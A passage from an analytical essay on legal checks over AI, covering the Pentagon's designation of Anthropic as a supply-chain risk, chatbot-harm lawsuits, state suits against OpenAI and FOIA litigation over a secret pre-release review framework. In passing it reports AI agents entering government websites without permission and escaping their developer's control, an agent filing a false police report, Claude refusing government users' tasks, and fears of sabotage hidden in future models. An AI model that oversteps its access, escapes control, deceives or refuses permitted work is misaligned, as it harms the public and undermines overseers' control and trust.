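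Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on statutory grounds, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. She argued that neighbouring words in the definition, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that "manipulate" means something deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that honestly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

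Some criticism from outside the court follows hers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) uses Congress's statements to support the narrower reading that the Institute for Law & AI also prefers. CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

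### How much judges should defer on security

Neither court doubted that the executive deserves deference on national security. They differed over how much evidence officials must produce before they receive it.

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not contest this, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model and that the Pentagon decides when to install it, so there was no emergency. Even with maximum deference to the government, she found no stated basis for suspecting sabotage.

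Katsas and Rao gave future versions more weight. AI changes so quickly that the Pentagon will soon need a new model, and Anthropic shapes each model's behaviour through training. As Katsas put it, the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The worry is reasonable because testing may not reveal everything a large model will do. But the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the case for singling out Anthropic rests on distrust of the company.

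The courts also read the evidence for that distrust differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. Lin found that in one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any designation, that he did not object to that use.

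Judicial deference to officials is easiest to defend when they have applied their expertise. Here the Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the contract negotiator, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Section 3252 also required Hegseth's letters to Congress to discuss milder measures, and they did not. Lin treated these failures as serious.

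The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving about procedure under the 2018 act. It held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the supporting documents, replied, and failed to change Hegseth's mind. Yet in August the same court had held in a case about the Chinese company Hesai that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a security risk. Lin relied on that decision. Under the approach in Anthropic's case, a secretary has little reason to hear a company out first, since he can punish it, reject its objections afterwards and cite the rejection as proof that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.

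### The case for leaving the choice to elected officials

In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the conservative writer Eastman (2026) welcomed the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A strong democratic argument supports this view. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and a president whom voters can remove commands the armed forces. If a company can forbid uses that the law allows, its unelected executives are making military policy. A judge who second-guesses the Pentagon's choice of supplier becomes another unelected decision-maker.

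This argument clearly supports the Pentagon's right not to buy Claude, which Anthropic never disputed. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). It is harder to say whether the Pentagon also needed a security designation.

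Katsas thought it did, because contractors had built Claude into their own products and services. Examining every use by every major contractor would have been slow, costly and uncertain, so Hegseth could reasonably make "a clean break". Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo. Katsas's argument supports some power to reach subcontractors, but it offers much weaker support for the language of sabotage and none for the government-wide ban.

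Democratic control also depends on officials using their powers for the purposes Congress intended. If Henderson is right about the 2018 act, her narrower reading is closer to what elected lawmakers decided than the majority's is.

### What the lawsuits have changed

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether to grant a rehearing on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

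In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to fight Lin's final judgment too. The litigation could last for years.

Even so, the lawsuit has had practical effects. The injunction lifted the government-wide ban within a month, and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos across several agencies. The lawsuit also made the government clarify its position. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances that government lawyers gave in court, including that the section 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work.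 Hegseth had told contractors in his post to end all business with Anthropic. The government eventually admitted that he had no statutory authority for that order, though he never withdrew it.

Lin's ruling on the post could help other developers. The government argued that the post was not a real agency decision because Hegseth lacked the power to make one. Lin held that a court could review it anyway because he had issued a clear command with immediate effect. If higher courts agree, officials will find it harder to avoid court review by issuing their orders on social media.

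Neither ruling protects the AI safety norm that started the dispute. Lin protected Anthropic's freedom to keep its limits without retaliation, but the Pentagon may buy from a company that sets no limits. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, Americans would still have no legal right to stop the military from using another model for the purposes Anthropic refused.

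Others supported the company, as the bystander model of self-enforcing limits requires. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacity. Neither OpenAI nor Google filed a brief in its own name.

### Whether the judges voted by party

Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, Joe Biden appointed Lin, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. The press report *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* adds that in Trump's first administration, Katsas was deputy counsel to the president and Rao worked in the White House budget office. Many judges have worked for the president who appointed them, so these jobs are weak evidence of bias, and four judges are too few to establish a pattern.

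Counts of rulings show a partisan pattern on the appeals courts. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that during 2025, Trump's appeals court appointees had voted in his favour 133 times and against him 12 times, or 92% in his favour, in cases about his second-term agenda. Trial judges have divided much less along party lines. The political scientist Adam Bonica counted rulings in the first months of 2025 and found that the administration lost about 72% of the time before Republican appointees and about 80% before Democratic ones.

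Neither count proves that judges put party above law. Plaintiffs choose where to sue and usually pick favourable courts, while the government chooses which defeats to appeal. Trump's appointees may also share his view of presidential power. A better test would be whether the same judges defer as readily to a Democratic president. The rule in Anthropic's case would let a Democratic defence secretary exclude a contractor whose conditions he disliked, and a judge who had accepted the rule under Trump but resisted that outcome would need to justify the difference.

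The trial court figures are encouraging for anyone who relies on judges to protect AI safety norms, because most Republican appointees do not appear to simply side with a Republican government. The appeals court figures matter more in a long dispute, because a developer may win before a trial judge and lose the benefit a few months later, depending on which three judges hear the appeal. Rehearing by the full court reduces the role of chance, but Democratic presidents appointed most of the D.C. Circuit's active judges, so if the full court reversed the panel, Republicans would accuse it of partisanship.

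### Whether officials obey

The most systematic early evidence on compliance with court rulings comes from the Washington Post, which examined 337 lawsuits against the administration in July 2025. Judges had ruled against the administration in 165 of them. In 57 of those, about 35%, plaintiffs or judges accused officials of defying or frustrating the court, for example by withholding information or continuing blocked actions under another name. Some of these accusations may have been wrong, but the count probably misses violations that nobody noticed.

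Many of the clearest failures have been in immigration cases. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, listed 96 court orders that he said immigration officials had violated in 74 cases that month. Most of the cases concerned people in detention, for whom even a few days' delay can make a ruling useless.

Anthropic has fared better. The government did not seek an emergency stay of Lin's injunction, and its lawyers later argued that the company had suffered little harm because agencies had not ended its contracts. Lin replied that agencies had not ended them because of her injunction. A rich company with excellent lawyers and a product the government wants is unusually well placed to make officials obey. Officials might comply much less consistently with a similar order won by a researcher or a small charity.

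### Limits on injunctions and independent regulators

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the case. Judges may still give complete relief to whoever sued. The ruling did little harm to Anthropic, which was challenging measures aimed at itself. It would matter more if the government imposed an unlawful condition on every AI developer, because one developer's victory might not protect the others.

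Plaintiffs have two main ways around the problem. One is a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, but courts normally require a class too large for its members to sue together, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Users or contractors would form a class more easily. The other is to ask a court to vacate an agency's decision, as Anthropic did. The Court left that remedy open in *CASA*, but it doesn't apply to the president's own orders.

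Other recent decisions affect the design of any AI regulator. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The Court has since narrowed that protection, holding in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not extend it to the single director of a powerful consumer finance agency.

In May 2025 the Court let Trump keep two officials out of office while their lawsuits continued, one from the National Labor Relations Board and one from the board that hears federal employees' appeals. It suggested that the Federal Reserve was different because of its unusual structure and history. In September it also let him keep Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission out of office while her lawsuit continued, and it agreed to decide whether to overrule the 1935 precedent, which involved the same agency.

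An AI regulator could not safely depend on what remains of that precedent. Under *Seila Law*, the president could remove at will a single director with power to license or block models. Members of a commission might eventually win in court, but the 2025 orders show that a president can remove them and run the agency without them while the case is pending. An AI regulator would also find it hard to claim a special history like the Federal Reserve's. CAISI is an ordinary unit of the Commerce Department and does not have the removal protections of an independent agency.

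Supporters of presidential control over agencies would welcome this, but it leaves judges more responsible for restraining the White House's own use of AI.

### Court capture in Hungary and Poland

Judges can do that work only while they are independent. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. It took control of nominations to the Constitutional Court, barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws, and enlarged it from 11 judges to 15. It then cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The European Union's highest court ruled against the retirement law in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

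Poland's Law and Justice party could not amend the constitution when it took power in 2015, so it broke the rules more openly. The president refused to swear in three constitutional judges whom the previous parliament had elected, and the government declined to publish some rulings it disliked. In 2017 parliament took control of most seats on the council that nominates judges. The party lost power in 2023, but its opponents have struggled to repair the courts. Presidents allied with Law and Justice could block new laws, and dismissing the judges the party had improperly appointed risked looking like another purge.

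American courts have not undergone anything comparable. Trump has filled vacancies by the normal procedure, and he cannot dismiss Lin for ruling against him because federal judges serve for life. But an American governing party could copy much of what Fidesz did without a constitutional amendment. Congress could use ordinary statutes to add seats to the Supreme Court and restrict much of what federal courts may hear, so the courts' independence depends partly on Congress choosing not to use these powers.

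## Courts as a check on AI companies

Someone suing to restrain an AI company such as OpenAI does not have to overcome the deference on national security that judges give the Pentagon, but usually no statute requires the safety practice the plaintiff wants. Lawyers therefore rely on general laws against carelessness, deception and the misuse of charitable money, most of them much older than AI.

### How general law can enforce a norm

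A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and the failure injures someone to whom it owed a duty of care. Courts judge what was reasonable partly by what the rest of the industry does, so a widely followed AI safety norm can gain legal force without legislation. If every leading developer but one tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks, a jury may well find that one careless.

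Custom is only evidence of reasonable care, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners had to pay for coal barges that sank in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. Under his later formula, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a safety test would cost a developer $10 million, mostly through delay, and would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. The test would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent even if every rival skipped it too. The rule matters because AI developers can weaken a custom together, as they might if others copied Anthropic's retreat from its central safety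 promise.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective design or a missing warning, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Companies dispute whether a chatbot is a product.

Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, and a state attorney general can usually enforce it without showing that anyone was hurt. It is well suited to broken safety promises, even those a developer had no duty to make. If a developer advertises thorough testing and doesn't do it, the advertisement may be unlawful. Charity law matters mainly for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and enforcing that duty normally falls to the state attorney general.

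Once a suit survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can reveal records a company never published. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, lawyers questioned the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Sam Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The transcript became public in late 2025, two years after the board briefly fired Altman.

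Companies can also use discovery against their critics. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. It asked one of them, a small group called Encode that had supported SB 53, for its communications about the bill. Such subpoenas might discourage critics who can't afford lawyers from speaking out again.

### Private suits over chatbot harms

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and let claims about the product's design go ahead. Late that year, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors. In January 2026 it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other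 families on undisclosed terms, so the public never saw the evidence a trial would have produced.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. A week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

Many more people have sued since. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had already brought a dozen suits in California's state courts when it filed four more on 14 October 2026. California has combined many of these cases in one coordinated proceeding, and the new ones will probably join it. Most of the cases concern what a chatbot told a vulnerable person. But plaintiffs will want the same kinds of records, such as test results and staff warnings before a launch, that would matter after an AI-enabled cyberattack.

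### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, the Republican James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction. It wants no new models without independent safety guardrails, no ChatGPT for minors in Florida, and an end to misleading claims about safety (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state's lawyers quoted OpenAI's calls for regulation and wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

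Eight more states sued separately on 14 October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans: those of Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eighth, Kris Mayes of Arizona, is a Democrat.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, but some of their complaints concern AI safety norms directly. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. No statute required that pledge, but the states are trying to use it as evidence of deception. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step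 instructions.

The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge would find such an order hard to supervise, since there is no agreed test of alignment with human values. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and the October suits are at an early stage.

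OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and its spokesman mentioned the pause when responding to Florida's motion, but the motion cannot have caused it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) dates the pause to the week before the motion, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. The states may deserve some credit for ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra guardrails that OpenAI launched in August, two months after Florida sued. By then the company also faced many private suits, so no single case explains the launch.

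### OpenAI's charitable purpose

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and later accused Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, of secretly turning to moneymaking. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

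Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors applied a three-year limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune.

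Two Democratic attorneys general secured safety conditions from OpenAI without a trial. To restructure, OpenAI needed to satisfy Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. It had planned to end its nonprofit's control over the business but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October 2025, they let a revised restructuring proceed on conditions. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

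This is the clearest case so far of law changing how a frontier developer governs safety. Jennings and Bonta could act before an injury occurred because charity law already gave them a say over the assets. The arrangement still depends on the committee being willing to stop a profitable release. OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it attributed the delay to concerns among its own researchers, so the delay is not clear evidence that the committee has used its power. Other states cannot use the same method against Google or Meta, because those companies were never charities.

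### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Nagle (2026) reported the filing the next day in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, written for Just Security. Matthew Platkin, a Democrat and former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen.

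Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July escape of OpenAI's agents and describes later incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of their own work. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

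- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property. California's unfair competition law lets a private plaintiff seek an injunction only if it has lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This may qualify, because in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted a medical association's diverted staff time as a loss, provided the spending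 served its existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter, which is a good reason to sue in state court in San Francisco.

The plaintiffs will probably have more trouble with the remedy. A single trial judge would have to halt the main work of five companies based on a few incidents and many predictions, when Congress and the president have chosen not to do so. An order aimed at agents that break into other people's systems would be much easier to defend, because such break-ins have already happened. No court had ruled by mid-November, and the suit has not visibly changed any company's conduct.

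Litigation can also undermine AI safety norms. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust case in which customers allege that the companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so developers that solve their collective action problem by agreeing to slow down together risk a lawsuit.

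### A skipped test, before and after an injury

Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then releases one without testing it. Nobody has been hurt, but a scientist with no connection to the company finds out and sues.

A member of the public who sues an AI company for breaking a safety promise probably lacks standing in federal court, because a slight increase in everyone's risk of an attack is not a concrete injury to her. In a California court, she would still have to show that she lost money or property. A subscriber who paid for the model because of the promise might meet that requirement, but few customers read the safety frameworks that contain such promises.

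She also has trouble showing that the company owes her a duty. The promise is not a contract with her, since she gave nothing in return for it. Negligence law sometimes holds people to protection they volunteered to provide, but generally only when someone is physically harmed. She could argue that the unfair competition law lets her seek an injunction based on a developer's duty under SB 53 to follow its framework, but the company would reply that the legislature deliberately gave enforcement to the attorney general.

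The plaintiff cannot show causation because skipping the test has not yet caused any harm, and she has no loss for a court to compensate. A judge could order the company to run the test, but the company might run it a few weeks into the case and then argue that there was nothing left to decide. The plaintiff's most useful step would be to tell the attorney general, who can enforce SB 53 or consumer law without showing an injury.

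If a terrorist used the model to make a pathogen that killed people, the victims' families would have standing. The company could hardly call the danger unforeseeable after naming it in its own framework. The test it promised but skipped would be evidence that a reasonable precaution was available. Discovery would probably show who decided to skip the test and why.

Causation remains difficult to prove because the families must show that testing would more likely than not have prevented the deaths. If the test had a 60% chance of revealing the danger, and the company had a 70% chance of acting on the result, the combined chance is only 42%, and the families lose. The company will also blame the terrorist, although that defense is weaker when the precaution was meant to stop such a crime. If the families overcome both problems, they can win compensation and perhaps punitive damages.

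The example also suggests that cautious company lawyers will recommend vague public promises, because precise ones help future plaintiffs more. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish something on each listed topic.

### Deterrence and its limits

Defenders of litigation reply that companies change their behaviour before a verdict. The chatbot cases support them, since Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections for minors while suits were pending. Developers can also see from social media cases how much they might have to pay. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts Meta's recent settlement over children's safety at $18 billion. Newsroom America reports that states won $942 million from Meta with a similar approach, so the two figures may cover different things.

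How far this applies to catastrophic risk depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for. In the earlier example, a $10 million test prevented $20 million of expected harm. If the developer expects victims to recover only 30% of their losses, the test saves it only $6 million in expected damages, so a developer that cares only about money will skip it. The problem grows with the size of the accident, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. As Irreplaceable Education Fund points out, Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Liability should therefore be less effective at deterring rare disasters than frequent, traceable injuries.

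Delay and secrecy weaken deterrence further. Musk's federal case took 21 months to reach a verdict, and OpenAI finished its restructuring seven months before the verdict. Judges often keep discovery material confidential, and a settlement may make that permanent. OpenAI's terms of use require private arbitration for most disputes with American customers, but they do not bind a state or an injured bystander who never used ChatGPT. A public plaintiff can also insist on disclosure, as Minnesota did in 1998 when its settlement with the tobacco companies required them to make millions of pages of internal documents public.

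Companies also use free-speech claims to challenge laws that would make lawsuits easier to win. In xAI's appeal over California's training-data law, the state argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, Law360 reports. Courts readily uphold laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts, but are more skeptical of laws that require them to state opinions. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked much of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI developer could argue that its published risk assessments are similar to those reports. A rule requiring raw test results would be safer from such a challenge because those results look much more like facts.

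### Politics in the state courts

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal law against deception and, according to Bot Mutiny, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But President Trump has already kept one of the commission's members out of office while she sued. A president cannot dismiss a state judge or attorney general, and nine states are pressing similar claims against OpenAI in nine courts. Pressure on one state or court would not stop the other cases.

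The eight October cases have the same lawyers and share long identical passages, so a flaw in one legal theory could defeat most of them. Congress could also override state law nationwide with one statute.

State enforcers have political interests of their own. Voters in more than forty states elect the attorney general, and the office is often a step towards becoming governor. Florida asked for its injunction five weeks before an election for the office. Four of the nine states, including Florida, filed outside the county that contains their capital, perhaps looking for friendlier judges or jurors. All nine sued only OpenAI. Republicans brought eight of the suits, which may raise the suspicion that they spared Musk's AI business because he is a major Republican donor.

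There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, Kentucky's Republican attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. Republican officials are also asking courts to restrict AI development while a Republican president tries to stop states from regulating it, which is hard to explain as obedience to the White House. Competition for votes seems to be pushing them to enforce the law, at least on children's safety, where parents in both parties are angry. No comparable group of voters is angry about skipped biosecurity tests, so an attorney general with limited staff may not pursue them.

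## Freedom-of-information law and government secrecy about AI

A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires no lawsuit, injury or lawyer, whereas someone suing an AI company can demand its internal documents only once the lawsuit is under way. But FOIA relies heavily on the cooperation of the officials it is supposed to expose, because an agency's own staff answer the requests.

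### How a request works

Suppose a researcher wants a report by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, on how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks. She writes to the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, and describes the report clearly enough for staff to find it. The department has 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances, to tell her what it will release and which exemptions it claims. Acknowledging the request is not enough to meet the deadline. If she can show an urgent need to inform the public, she can ask for priority, and the department must decide within ten calendar days whether to grant it.

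Staff then search for the report and review it. They may withhold exempt passages but must release the rest if they can reasonably separate it. Since 2016, they have been able to withhold an exempt passage only if they foresee some harm from disclosing it or another law forbids its disclosure. If they refuse, the researcher can appeal within the department, which has another 20 working days to reply. If the department misses its deadlines, she can go straight to court.

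In court, the agency normally produces a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it, without revealing the contents. The judge can also read the records in private. Judges consider a refusal afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and make the agency justify withholding, according to a summary of the standard by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. This standard is formally much less deferential than the review Anthropic received from the D.C. Circuit, but in practice judges give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements about national security.

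Four of the nine exemptions are especially relevant to AI:

| Exemption | What it protects | An AI record it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | The test score at which officials treat a model as dangerous |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | A software flaw that a company reported under a cybersecurity law |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | A developer's own tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons |
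| 5 | Internal advice, drafts, legal advice and presidential communications | A CAISI memo recommending that a developer delay a release |

### When a developer's test results become requestable

FOIA covers a developer's test results only if an agency holds them, and the agency's right to see them is not enough. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private researchers' data were not agency records even though the government had funded the work and had a right to see the data. If CAISI's staff look at results at the developer's offices and take no copies or notes, there may be no agency record to request.

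If CAISI does take a copy, Exemption 4 becomes the main obstacle to disclosure. For decades, courts generally treated business information as confidential if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food stamp payments. The Court held, six to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

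An AI developer can easily meet that standard because it already keeps most unpublished test results private and can ask CAISI to promise confidentiality before handing them over. Under the old test, a requester could have argued that a result revealing weak safeguards would embarrass the developer without helping its rivals, but that argument is now much less useful.

Requesters still have two decent arguments. Exemption 4 covers information that an agency obtained from someone else, so it applies more clearly to a developer's tests than to tests CAISI ran itself. Some judges have held that the 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee harm before withholding business information. But if an agency plans to release a developer's data, the developer can sue to prevent it.

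*Argus Leader* also has a sensible policy defence. No federal law requires developers to give CAISI their test results, and they would probably share less if competitors could obtain whatever they shared through a freedom-of-information request.

Records laws have been more useful for finding out how governments use AI. For a 2016 report on facial recognition, researchers at Georgetown Law sent records requests to more than 100 police departments and found that police could search databases containing the faces of about 117 million American adults. Federal agencies do not always cooperate with such requests. According to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026), the military news site The War Horse has had to sue for records of how senior military officials use generative AI.

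### The suit over the pre-release review framework

The most important FOIA case about AI safety so far concerns the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text and legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July. Protect Democracy wanted the request given priority because officials might be applying the secret rules to another new model every few weeks.

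Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes how the agencies responded to its requests. On 17 August the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". This is believable, since the office is small and its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions a single full-time contract specialist. The science office told Protect Democracy to submit its request another way. Commerce and the Treasury did not decide whether to prioritise the requests within the ten days allowed, although agencies met that deadline for 91% of such requests in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

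Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for its original request, and asked for a preliminary injunction. It stressed in the complaint that it wanted only the procedures, terms, participants and criteria for access, not the government's classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The lawsuit seems to have sped up the response. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported in mid-September that the government had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages, though he described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On 15 September the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to companies, the documents identifying "trusted partners" under the framework (organisations that the government allows to use a model early), and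 records of the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found in those categories, a total of 30 records and 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it:

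| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners to AI labs, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government listed no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

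Even a complete refusal revealed that the framework is seven pages long, and that officials were naming approved early users to the labs five weeks before the date on the framework. The only record the government identified on legal authority is a draft of the executive order, which is more than two months older than the framework. Perhaps nobody wrote a separate legal justification for the framework, or the search missed it.

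The 28 messages would be the most useful records for checking whether officials favoured political allies. The government says it is withholding them because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Customer lists are a standard example of confidential business information, but the government's choice of which customers to approve is a public decision, and it is hard to see why a company's interest in privacy should cover it.

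### Whether the framework was classified

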